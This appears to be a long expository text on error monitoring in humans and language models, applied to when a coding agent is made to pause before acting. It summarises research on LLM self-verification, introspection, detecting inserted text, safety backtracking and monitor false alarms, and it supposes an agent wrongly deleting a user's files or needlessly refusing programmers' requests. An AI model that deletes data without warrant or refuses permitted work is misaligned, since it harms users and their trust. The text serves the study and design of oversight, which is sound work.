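A second brain response, a positive wave called the error positivity (Pe), may be closer to what people can report. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, it follows the ERN by about 200 to 400 milliseconds and probably has more widespread sources. The ERN appears even when people fail to notice an error, while the Pe differs more clearly between noticed and unnoticed errors. In a language model, too, a quick internal error signal and a considered report might not match.

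### Monitoring speech from inside and outside

Speaking is closer than pressing keys to what a language model does, and psychologists have long argued about how speakers catch their errors. In the 1980s, Willem Levelt proposed the perceptual loop theory, in which speakers use the same process that lets them understand others to check their own speech, whether aloud or in their heads, against what they meant to say. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, credits the theory with covering a wide range of problems, since speakers can notice ambiguity or incoherence in their own speech as well as wrong sounds, just as listeners can. But the loop can check words only after they have been formed.

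Nozari argues that the language production system monitors itself by measuring conflict between words. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active, the system can delay the choice or apply more control. Nozari compares this monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any knowledge of what a fire is.

Conflict monitoring answers an objection that defeated John Laver's older theory, in which each stage of production compared its output with the correct target. If a stage already had the correct target, why did it not produce that in the first place? The same question arises when someone asks a language model to compare its answer with the right one. A conflict monitor needs no target because it responds only to how closely the possible outputs compete.

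The best evidence for Nozari's account comes from people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Among 29 of them, the estimated strength of the connections between meanings and words predicted how many errors of meaning each person caught, while comprehension scores did not. If people caught errors mainly by listening, comprehension should have mattered more. In another analysis, speakers with aphasia rejected a word without offering another for 38 percent of errors of meaning and 8 percent of errors of sound, and these rejections came faster than repairs. They could tell that a word was wrong before finding the right one, or without ever finding it.

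Ardi Roelofs defends comprehension-based monitoring, proposing that a planned word passes internally from production to comprehension, where a set of rules checks it. In reply, Nozari objects that the rules need explaining and that this route is slower than feedback within production. Nozari also argues that no single monitor can cover everything from the loudness of a voice to the needs of an audience.

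Other evidence also suggests that people have several monitors. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes research in which speakers caught some errors late, and did so just as well when noise masked their own voices. They therefore did not need to hear the errors, though they may have felt them in the movements of the mouth. In *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production*, the size of people's ERNs when they stumbled over tongue twisters did not correlate with the size of their ERNs in a flanker task. The speech task yielded few errors, so the measurements may have been too imprecise to show a relationship, but people may also monitor speech and key presses separately.

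A program that reads token probabilities resembles Nozari's monitor, and one that gives a finished command back to the model for review resembles Levelt's. During a review, the model can consider the user's goal and the whole plan, which token probabilities cannot capture. But the same network writes and reviews the command, so if the agent wrongly believes that `data_old` holds leftovers, it will probably still believe so during the review.

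In an experiment published in *Science* in 2010, Logan and Crump had skilled typists copy words while a program secretly altered what appeared on the screen. It corrected some of their real errors and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. When asked about mistakes, the typists went by the screen, accepting blame for inserted errors and taking credit for corrected words. But their typing slowed after real errors, even those the program had corrected, and did not slow after inserted ones. Apparently, one process monitors the keystrokes and another monitors the visible result.

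### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017) gave a mathematical account of how a system can come to doubt a choice it has just made. Suppose the correct response d is either +1 (right) or −1 (left). The system receives a noisy signal, X_act, drawn from a normal curve centred on d, and responds "right" if the signal is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from that same signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, the probability that the response is correct is

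1 / (1 + exp(−2|X_act|))

Since |X_act| is never negative, this probability never falls below 50 percent. The system can assign low confidence to its response, but it can never rate the other response as more likely to be right.

In a second-order model, confidence comes from another signal, X_conf, whose noise only partly overlaps with the noise in X_act. The evaluation also takes into account which response the system gave. Suppose X_act is 0.2, so the system responds "right" with a first-order confidence of 60 percent. Suppose also that X_conf is −1.5 and that its noise is independent, again with a standard deviation of 1. The log odds that "right" is correct are

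2 × (−1.5) + ln(0.84 / 0.16) ≈ −1.34

which corresponds to a confidence of 21 percent. The system now judges that it has made an error. The second term is there because such a system responds "right" on 84 percent of trials when right is correct and on 16 percent when left is correct, so the response is itself some evidence in its own favour. If the two signals were always identical, the second-order model would reduce to the first-order one.

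A language model that always picks its most probable token resembles the first-order system, because the probabilities behind its choice can never favour a different token. If it gives "Sydney" 50 percent and "Canberra" 40 percent, it writes "Sydney", and "Sydney" will still rank first if it checks the same probabilities again.

Token probabilities can still help detect an error. With thousands of tokens to choose from, the most probable one may have a probability of only 30 percent, and a low figure often accompanies a wrong answer. Choosing the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose the model starts an answer with a token at 60 percent, and the best continuation from there has 50 percent, so the whole answer has a probability of 30 percent. Another answer that starts with a token at 40 percent and continues with one at 90 percent has a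 probability of 36 percent. A program would have to run the model on the second answer too to discover that it is more probable.

### A model's verdict on its own answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have a second-order signal. Daw co-authored both this paper and the 2017 theory. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions without a reasoning trace, always choosing the most probable token, and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and finally asked it to answer again.

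Gemma's first answers were right 75.5 percent of the time. It endorsed 98 percent of its correct answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. If a "no" counts as a warning, the hit rate was 32 percent and the false-alarm rate 2 percent. Sensitivity was fairly good, with a d' of 1.67, but the criterion was too biased against warning, at 1.34. Kumaran and colleagues report it as −1.34 because they count "yes" as the response.

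A designer can change the criterion without retraining the model, because a program can read the probability of "no" as well as the model's written answer. If the values for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a neutral threshold at the same d' would catch about 80 percent of the errors but also flag about 20 percent of the correct answers. Because Gemma was usually right, only slightly more than half of all warnings would identify actual errors.

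To find out where the verdicts came from, Kumaran and colleagues looked only at the wrong answers and tried to predict which ones Gemma would reject. The average log probability of the answer's tokens predicted rejection no better than guessing (AUROC 0.481). Gemma's stated confidence did better (0.737), and adding the log probability to it did not improve the prediction. The evaluation therefore seems to draw on something other than the probabilities that produced the answer, as a second-order model predicts.

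These two figures measure agreement with Gemma's own verdict, but a pause rule should depend on whether the answer is wrong. Log probability scored 0.76 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence did no better, at 0.74. Stated confidence was closer to Gemma's actual success rate, with an average gap of 0.13 compared with 0.20 for log probability.

Probes predicted the verdict much better than other measures did. Kumaran and colleagues applied them to Gemma's activations at the line break just after the answer. A model's activations at any position depend only on the text up to that point, so these could not reflect the request for a verdict, which came later. In layer 30, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986 across all answers and 0.958 across the wrong ones, compared with 0.908 and 0.715 for the best combination of other measures. Gemma's verdict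 was therefore largely determined before the request. A program could use a probe to predict the verdict without requesting it, which would save computation, but a probe trained this way also learns to miss the errors that Gemma misses.

These activations could predict a verdict without helping to cause it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether they help cause it on 1,000 questions, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

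- **Corrupting the answer:** They replaced the input for the answer's tokens with average values, which made Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09.
- **Restoring one position:** Putting back the original activations at the line break in layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the answer's last token in layer 15 recovered all of it. Some later positions also allowed a probe to predict the verdict, but restoring them had no effect.
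- **Removing one position:** In otherwise normal runs, replacing the activations at the line break with average values barely changed d'. Doing so at the last token of the answer reduced it to −0.21 in layer 22. In layer 27, removing both lowered d' to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the last token alone.

The activations at the line break can therefore support the verdict, but Gemma does not depend on them, since the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At later positions, a probe could predict the verdict but restoring the activations had no effect, so a high probe score does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

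Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent on the second attempt. Gemma changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had endorsed. About a third of these 856 changes produced a right answer. None of Gemma's outputs predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did so slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614, and a similar probe on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.774. Detecting an error therefore does not ensure that a model can correct it, and the design of the pause has to address correction separately.

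Gemma may simply be reading its answer rather than monitoring itself, since the answer appeared in a new prompt, much as anyone else's would. When the researchers substituted wrong answers that Gemma had not given, it rejected them more reliably than its own, with a d' of 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. This resembles Levelt's listener, who applies the same process to all speech. Kumaran and colleagues compare it with memory, where a person may fail to recall a name yet recognise that a suggested name is wrong. On either interpretation, the benefit comes from judging a finished answer, which is a different task from producing one.

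### Errors that a model misses in its own text

A model's wrong answers are usually the ones it finds most plausible, so they are harder for it to reject no matter who wrote them. Gemma's better performance on substituted answers therefore does not show that it favours its own answers. A fair comparison has to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have made it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this by inserting identical errors into either the user's message or the model's own reply. In a simple case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the inserted answer is 3. When the error appeared in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2. When it appeared in the model's reply, the model ended its turn without a correction. Tsui measured the gap as

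blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 percent means that the model recovers equally well from a user's error and from an error in its own reply, and 100 percent means that it never recovers from its own. For example, one model reached the right answer 90.6 percent of the time after a user's error and 46.2 percent after its own, a blind spot of 49 percent. The average across 14 open-weight models that do not write reasoning traces was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

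The models had the information needed to correct these errors, so their failure to do so had another cause. Tsui found that words such as "wait" and "however" are almost absent from the training data for ordinary chat models but common in data from reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. Without that word, a chat model tends to end its turn before any further processing can detect the error.

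Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered better from errors in their own replies. The 64.5 percent figure therefore does not apply to the many current models that write reasoning traces by default.

Results from inserted errors also do not measure how often models overlook their natural mistakes, because models could usually recognise the inserted errors, while many natural mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. A designer could have a program show the agent its draft command as though someone else had written it. That requires one extra run and may catch some slips, but Tsui's results suggest that most errors would go undetected.

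In Tsui's design, the model has to respond in a new turn after an error in the user's message, but not after an error in its own reply. The gap may therefore reflect where the error appears in the conversation as well as who appears to have written it.

### Telling an inserted word from an intended one

An agent might intend to list the contents of `data_old` but write a command that deletes them. A monitor could catch this slip by comparing the command with the intention, without knowing whether the directory mattered. This would resemble the process described by the mismatch account of the ERN, and it could work only if the model kept some record of what it had intended.

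In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for such a record in Anthropic's Claude models. A model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

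Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect. Lindsey also checked that Opus 4.1 could still copy out the sentence, so it had not lost track of what it had read. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations as well as rereading the text. Like Logan and Crump's typists, it could be wrong about whether it had written a word.

*From Simulation to Enaction* tested the same ability in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked it to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone had inserted that opening. Llama correctly reported that someone had. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe haggis, so that the apparent intention matched the answer. Before the swap, the probability that Llama reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 across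 five subjects, including foods and sports. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made Llama report that answers it had chosen freely were inserted.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama gave its verdict, so Llama apparently compares the answer with its intention only when asked. This comparison is separate from the rise in entropy when a text departs from the model's planned topic. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. A program that monitors entropy and one that asks the model about its intentions therefore use different signals.

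Some researchers doubt that reports like these amount to self-monitoring. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined a related test in which a model has to detect whether researchers have altered its activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often reported alterations in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They did not test inserted words, and their explanation fits the swaps in Llama less well because the swaps show what the model compares. Even a general signal that something is unusual could help a model decide when to pause, though it would also be triggered whenever a user made an unusual but legitimate request.

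Most of the direct replications also concern altered activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites one in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a study in which a little extra training let models detect up to 95.5 percent of alterations without false alarms.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models notice inserted text. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself. With the most effective prompt, it recognised 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

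False alarms were common, however, when the model judged work by agents. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 records of coding tasks and asked whether it had written the earlier steps. It answered no for nearly all of them, including most of its own successful work. A rule that paused the agent whenever it gave that answer would stop it at almost every step.

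## Predicting errors and harm before acting

The signals described so far come from a choice the agent is making or has just made. People also learn which situations tend to produce mistakes, and they can take more care in them before any choice comes up. If a coding agent has twice deleted the wrong files from shared directories, it has a reason to pause before acting in another one, even when its next command seems obvious.

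### Learning where errors happen

In 2005, the psychologists Joshua Brown and Todd Braver proposed that the ACC learns how likely an error is in each situation. Under this error-likelihood theory, the ACC responds to conflicting stimuli because they have often led to mistakes. A fair test required a situation in which errors were likely but the stimuli did not conflict.

*Brain region learns to anticipate risk, provides early warnings*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which participants saw a blue or white dash turn into an arrow and pressed the button for its direction. On a third of trials, a larger arrow then appeared, pointing the other way, and participants had to switch buttons. The later the larger arrow appeared, the harder it was to switch.

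A program adjusted this delay separately for each colour. Gunzelmann and Moore (2012), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Neuropsychological Function and Cognitive Performance*, report that an error shortened the delay by 50 milliseconds for either colour, while a correct switch lengthened it by 50 milliseconds for blue and by only 2 for white. The delay settles where these changes cancel out. If p is the error rate, this happens for blue when 50p = 50(1 − p), which gives 50 percent, and for white when 50p = 2(1 − p), which gives about 4 percent. The colour therefore came to signal how likely an error was.

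The critical comparison used trials with only one arrow and a correct response. The conflict model predicted no difference between the colours on these trials, but the error-likelihood model predicted more ACC activity after blue. Brain scans showed more activity after blue, and the difference grew with practice, even in participants who were largely unaware of what the colours meant.

A simple rule shows how a cue can acquire this meaning. Alexander and Brown (2017), in *The Role of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Prediction Error*, trace such rules to the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn that one event predicts another. With a single cue, it reduces to

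V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the predicted chance of an error after the cue, r is 1 if an error occurs and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.1, an error after a blue cue raises V to 0.10, a correct response lowers it to 0.09, and another error raises it to about 0.18. If half of the responses are errors, V averages about 0.44 after 20 trials and then hovers around 0.50. For the white cue, V settles near 0.04.

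### Comparing expected and actual outcomes

Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, point out that the error-likelihood model could not reproduce one of the 2005 study's own results, in which the ACC responded more strongly to errors after the low-error cue. If the ACC only signalled the chance of an error, its response should have been larger after the high-error cue.

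Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, addressed this with the predicted response-outcome model. It learns a separate prediction for each combination of a response and an outcome, whether good or bad, and for when the outcome should occur. It then measures how strongly it had predicted things that failed to happen, which Alexander and Brown call negative surprise:

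ω = Σ_i max(V_i − r_i, 0)

V_i is the predicted probability of outcome i, and r_i is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to a simplified case with two outcomes, correct and error, after the model has learned their probabilities.

| Error rate after the cue | Negative surprise after an error | Negative surprise after a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
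| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An error after the 4 percent cue produces a large response because success was strongly predicted. The same reasoning explains why the ERN is larger after errors on easy congruent flanker trials, but the conflict model explains that result too. The prediction in the 70 percent row is more distinctive, because there a correct response should produce more activity than an error. Alexander and Brown cite experiments that found this reversal, which the conflict theory has trouble explaining because correct responses should leave little conflict.

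The full model also predicts which buttons a person will press. A conflicting flanker adds a prediction of the wrong press to an already strong prediction of the right one, so total activity rises. Activity should rise even if the two presses don't conflict. Brown tested this in 2009 and found similar ACC activity whether participants pressed both buttons together or had to choose between them.

A program could compute a version of negative surprise for an agent. Before listing the contents of `data_old`, the agent could record that it expects object files from an earlier build. If the listing contains none, that would be a reason for the program to hold back the deletion, even if the agent remains confident. A check of token entropy or of the command alone would not use the missing files as evidence.

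### Tests of conflict against error likelihood

Other researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect of the coloured cue. *Error likelihood prediction in the medial frontal cortex* (Nieuwenhuis, Schweizer and colleagues, 2007) reported two brain-scanning experiments and one that recorded voltages at the scalp. Botvinick, who had developed the rival conflict theory, was a co-author. All three experiments found the usual responses to errors, conflict and negative feedback, but none found an effect of cues that signalled a high error rate, or any sign that one developed with learning.

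Gunzelmann and Moore tested whether people respond differently after the cue, as they should if it recruits control. They gave 33 people the 2005 task with more trials, and response times on single-arrow trials were indistinguishable between the colours. Only nine participants could say what the colours meant. They also argue that longer trials could explain most of the 2005 imaging results, but concede that this doesn't account for the imaging difference on single-arrow trials.

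Brown and Braver's side of the dispute pointed to differences between people. Alexander and Brown (2010), in *Computational models of performance monitoring and cognitive control*, suggest that the effect is strongest in people who avoid risk and nearly absent in those who seek it. The evidence is a 2007 experiment that also varied the cost of a mistake. Its 21 participants earned 2 cents for a correct response and either 1 cent or nothing for an error, depending on the cue, so a mistake cost them 1 or 2 cents. The error rates were 30 and 70 percent, which made the outcome equally hard to predict in both cases.

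The revised theory predicted that ACC activity would rise with the expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. The four cues had expected losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.4 cents. Among the eight participants who were most averse to gambling, a higher error rate and a higher cost each increased activity in one part of the ACC. The other 13 showed neither effect there. But the 1.4-cent cue did not produce reliably more activity than the 0.3-cent cue, although the theory predicted the largest difference between these two. The researchers also chose this part of the ACC because it showed both effects in the same eight people, and choosing a region this way tends to exaggerate the size of the effects.

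A 2009 experiment instead used response speed to distinguish between the theories. In simulations, fast responses involved little conflict but many errors, because the system acted before it had processed the stimulus, while slow responses involved more conflict and fewer errors. A voltage change thought to come from the ACC was larger on slow trials, as the conflict theory predicted. The predicted response-outcome model can also produce this result, because the expected response is absent for longer on slow trials. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the simple error-likelihood theory than against the later model.

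Damage to the ACC seems to impair some kind of early warning. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, tested five patients with damage centred on the upper part of the ACC. In a flanker task, the patients corrected 66 percent of their errors, about as many as healthy participants, but took 709 milliseconds to do so instead of 223. In a memory task, participants pressed one key if they were certain of a response and another if they were only somewhat certain. Healthy participants chose "somewhat certain" for 70 percent of their false alarms, compared with 14 percent for the patients, but only three patients and four healthy participants made enough of these errors to include. The healthy participants' doubt could have come from conflict during the trial or from learned expectations, so the result supports early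 warning but does not show which theory is correct.

These experiments provide much stronger evidence for a brain response to unexpected outcomes than for a learned alarm that cues trigger in advance. A designer can still build such an alarm, but human behaviour isn't good evidence that it would prevent mistakes.

### From a prediction to a change in behaviour

The 2011 model could use its predictions to inhibit actions, but its surprise signal affected behaviour only by changing how fast the model learned. The model learned more slowly when surprises were large, on the grounds that a rare event is probably noise. This makes sense in a task with hundreds of similar trials, but an agent that loses a user's only copy of some records should not treat the loss as noise.

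*Foraging Value, Risk Avoidance, and Multiple Control Signals* (Brown and Alexander, 2017) revised the model to multiply each outcome by θ, a number for how bad it is, before learning from it. If an outcome occurs with probability p, its prediction settles near θ × p instead of p, so rare but serious outcomes can dominate. The prediction can suppress an action that tends to end badly and weakly activate a better one.

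After a bad surprise, the revised model also suppresses the action that led to it. If no other surprise follows, the suppression falls to a quarter of its previous strength on each trial, so about 6 percent remains after two trials. A pause rule could also become stricter after a mistake and then relax, but two deletions without a problem would be weak evidence that a third is safe.

### Whether a language model can predict its own failures

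For a language model, the equivalent of the coloured cue is the question or task it receives before writing anything. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the chance that they knew the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. The estimates worked well on questions like those in training. On other tasks, they still helped to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were less well calibrated, so an estimate of 80 percent no longer meant that the model was right about 80 percent of the time.

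Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar limit in probes of a model's activations. They recorded the activations after the model had read a question but before it generated a token, then trained a probe to predict whether its answer would be correct. Across three families of open-weight models, probes trained on trivia also worked on other tests of factual knowledge, and predicted correctness there better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

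That difference makes sense if the probe mainly detects whether the model has a fact stored. A calculation can fail at a step the model has not yet taken, and the activations before the first token may contain little information about which step that will be. Most of a coding agent's work is more like calculation than recall, since the agent may know how to delete a directory but be wrong about whether a particular directory should be deleted.

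In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on whole tasks, including tasks with many steps. Every model was overconfident, though most could rank tasks by difficulty better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking, though Claude models did show such a trend. Reasoning models did no better than others. On the longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked.

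Constant overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If a model's stated confidence is 90 percent on tasks it completes 60 percent of the time, a designer can make it pause whenever its confidence is below a threshold set above 90 percent. This doesn't work if the overconfidence grows during the task, because a fixed threshold lets more mistakes through near the end, when an agent is often about to delete temporary files or publish its work.

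Barkan and colleagues also gave models a record of their earlier successes and failures. Some became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others hardly changed. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so such a record takes the place of the learning rule. A program has to store what went wrong and show it to the model at the right time, and each model has to be tested to see whether it uses the information.

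### Turning back from a harmful reply

Predicting errors does little to warn of a reply that is accurate but harmful. Detecting harm requires a separate signal, which may become clear only after the model has started to write. For example, a request can look harmless until the model reaches the third paragraph of its reply.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to notice when they have begun an unsafe reply and start again. Each training example contained the beginning of an unsafe reply, a special reset marker, and then a safe reply. When a trained model produces the marker, the program discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows. In their tests, this reduced the share of unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B from 6.1 to 1.5 percent without making the model less helpful. The reset works only if the user has not yet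 seen the discarded text, so a program that displays each word as it is generated loses part of the benefit.

Restarting a long reply also wastes work when only one passage is a problem. In *Backtracking for Safety*, Sel and colleagues (2025) trained models to return to an earlier safe point and rewrite from there, which keeps the harmless part.

Another method needs no retraining. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) observed that models readily refuse at the start of a reply but seldom stop once they have begun a harmful one. They attributed this to safety training tying refusal to the markers that open the model's turn. When they reinserted these markers partway through a reply, the models reassessed what they had written and refused almost every time, even after thousands of tokens of harmful text. The method caused few needless refusals. As with the word "Wait"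 in Tsui's experiments on errors, the models could already recognise the problem but did not act on it without a prompt.

Even a low rate of needless refusal can be a problem, because harmful replies are rare and a monitor may check each reply many times. Suppose a monitor checks every 100 tokens and wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless passages. If its mistakes are independent, a harmless reply of 2,000 tokens has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of being interrupted at least once. Mistakes on the same reply are usually correlated, which would lower the figure, but a false-alarm rate measured on single passages still can't be applied directly to whole replies.

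False alarms also affect some users more than others. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built a test called *XSTest* from 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A monitor that has learned to associate certain words with harm will keep interrupting programmers, nurses and crime novelists. These users wait only slightly longer if the model resets and answers again, but they get no answer if it refuses. The same monitor can therefore be acceptable for triggering resets but not refusals.

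### What learned prediction adds, and where it fails

A learned predictor can warn an agent that a habitual action is dangerous in the current setting, even when the agent is confident. An agent that has deleted fifty build directories may give the fifty-first deletion a probability of 99 percent, so measures of conflict will stay low. A predictor that has learned from earlier accidents can still flag the deletion because this directory is shared or has no backup.

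A predictor of harm, however, must be trained on enough accidents. If one deletion in 100 destroys something valuable, an agent has to make about 69 deletions before it has an even chance of causing at least one loss. Learning from its own experience would therefore be slow and harmful, so a designer would have to train the predictor on other agents' accidents or on invented ones. Probes trained on trivia were much less useful on mathematics, so a predictor trained on deleted files may not detect the danger in a payment or a change to access permissions.

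Successful pauses can also make the predictor less accurate. Suppose it learns that half of the agent's deletions in shared directories are mistakes, and pauses then prevent nearly all of those mistakes. If the program records only final outcomes, deletions there will look safe, and the learning rule will lower V until the pauses stop. To avoid this, the program has to record whether each command it held back would have been a mistake.

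Situations can also change without any visible sign. In Gunzelmann and Moore's experiment, the two colours swapped error rates halfway through, and only one participant reported noticing. With a learning rate of 0.1, a prediction needs about seven trials to move halfway to its new value. An agent may issue its first deletion on a newly connected storage system with full confidence and no record of past accidents, and then neither conflict nor learned prediction will make it pause.

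## Deciding whether a pause is worth its cost

When an agent is warned that a command may be wrong, it still has to decide whether to stop. Checking takes time, can miss the mistake, and can delay a command that was fine. Similarly, conflict in people can show that a task needs more control without showing that the task is worth the effort. Two of the psychologists behind the conflict theory later helped develop a successor that compares the benefits of control with its drawbacks.

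### The expected value of control

In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) divide cognitive control into three functions. Monitoring tracks the situation, including conflict, slow responses, errors and pain. Specification decides what control to apply, and regulation applies it, for example by strengthening the colour pathway in the Stroop network. They assign monitoring and specification to the ACC and regulation mainly to the lateral prefrontal cortex. In the coding agent, reading the token probabilities is monitoring, applying the pause rule is specification, and holding back the command while a check runs is regulation.

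Specification has to settle both the identity of a control signal, meaning what it changes, and its intensity, meaning how strongly. In the Stroop task, the identity might be "name the colour" and the intensity how strongly that task unit is active. For an agent, the identity might be listing a directory, rereading the instructions or asking the user, and the intensity might be the number of files it opens or tokens it writes. The expected value of control, or EVC, of a signal is

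EVC(signal, state) = Σ_i Pr(outcome_i | signal, state) × Value(outcome_i) − Cost(signal)

The state includes the person's surroundings and their own condition. The sum runs over all possible outcomes of applying the signal, and the cost rises with the signal's intensity. According to the theory, the brain compares the available signals and applies the one with the highest EVC.

The value of an outcome includes what the person can do next. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the EVC of the best signal available afterwards, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Without the future term, an agent would never list the contents of `data_old`, because listing them protects nothing by itself. Listing them helps because the agent can then cancel the deletion or ask the user.

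### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an action has a 5 percent chance of being an error that loses 1,000 units, where a unit could be a second of the user's time. A check uses 10 units and catches 60 percent of errors. It also wrongly delays 10 percent of sound actions, and each delay loses 20 units. The table applies the EVC equation to these invented figures.

| Outcome | Value | Chance without the check | Chance with the check |
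|---|---|---|---|
| Error goes through | −1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| Check catches the error | 0 | 0% | 3% |
| Sound action goes ahead | 0 | 95% | 85.5% |
| Check holds up a sound action | −20 | 0% | 9.5% |
| **Expected value, after the cost of the check** | | **−50** | **−31.9** |

The check gains 18.1 units per action. If an error cost only 200 units, the check would lose 5.9. In general,

gain = p × h × L − k − (1 − p) × f × d

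where p is the chance of an error, h is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss from an error, k is the cost of the check, f is the share of sound actions it holds up, and d is the cost of each delay. With these figures, the check breaks even when an error costs about 397 units.

Solving the same formula for p gives the threshold that a pause rule needs. The check is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 9.8 percent if the loss is 200 units, 2 percent if it is 1,000, and 0.2 percent if it is 10,000. A single threshold on the model's uncertainty therefore can't suit both a code comment and a deletion.

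High stakes do not rescue a check that rarely works, as the gains below show for checks with different catch rates.

| Share of errors caught | Loss of 200 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −5.9 | 18.1 | 288.1 |
| 20% | −9.9 | −1.9 | 88.1 |
| 2% | −11.7 | −10.9 | −1.9 |

Tsui found catch rates of 4.3 to 10.8 percent for errors that models had left uncorrected. With the other figures unchanged, a check would break even if an error caused a loss of about 5,500 units at the lowest rate, or about 2,200 at the highest.

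The formula also assumes that catching an error prevents the loss. That is true of a deletion, which the agent can cancel without knowing what it should have deleted instead. It's less true of an answer, since only about a third of Gemma's revisions were right. If catching an error prevented the loss only a third of the time, the gain of 18.1 units would become a loss of 1.9.

The threshold for rejecting an answer during the check should also depend on the stakes. Gemma's written verdicts caught 32 percent of its errors and rejected 2 percent of its correct answers, while a neutral threshold on the same signal would catch about 80 percent of errors and reject about 20 percent of correct answers. If an error loses 1,000 units and catching it prevents the loss, the written verdict gains 5.6 units and the neutral threshold gains 26.2. The extra false alarms are worth accepting when a delay means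 a loss of 20 units, but they might not be if each one interrupted a person.

A designer will rarely know the loss precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. For `data_old`, with its 1 percent chance of an 80-hour loss, the original check gains about 1,700 seconds. It would still gain about 5 seconds even if the loss estimate were 100 times too high. No check can save more than the expected loss, which was 18 seconds for the code comment. The designer can therefore rule out any check on the comment that takes longer than that, without estimating how well it works.

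### The value of a computation

Computer scientists had already worked on a more general version of this problem. In 1991, Russell and Wefald described rational metareasoning, in which an agent reasons about which computations are worth carrying out. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give their central quantity, the value of computation, which in simplified form is

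VOC(c, b) = E[value of the best action under b′ − value of the best action under b] − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it would believe after the computation c, and E averages over the beliefs it might end up with. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

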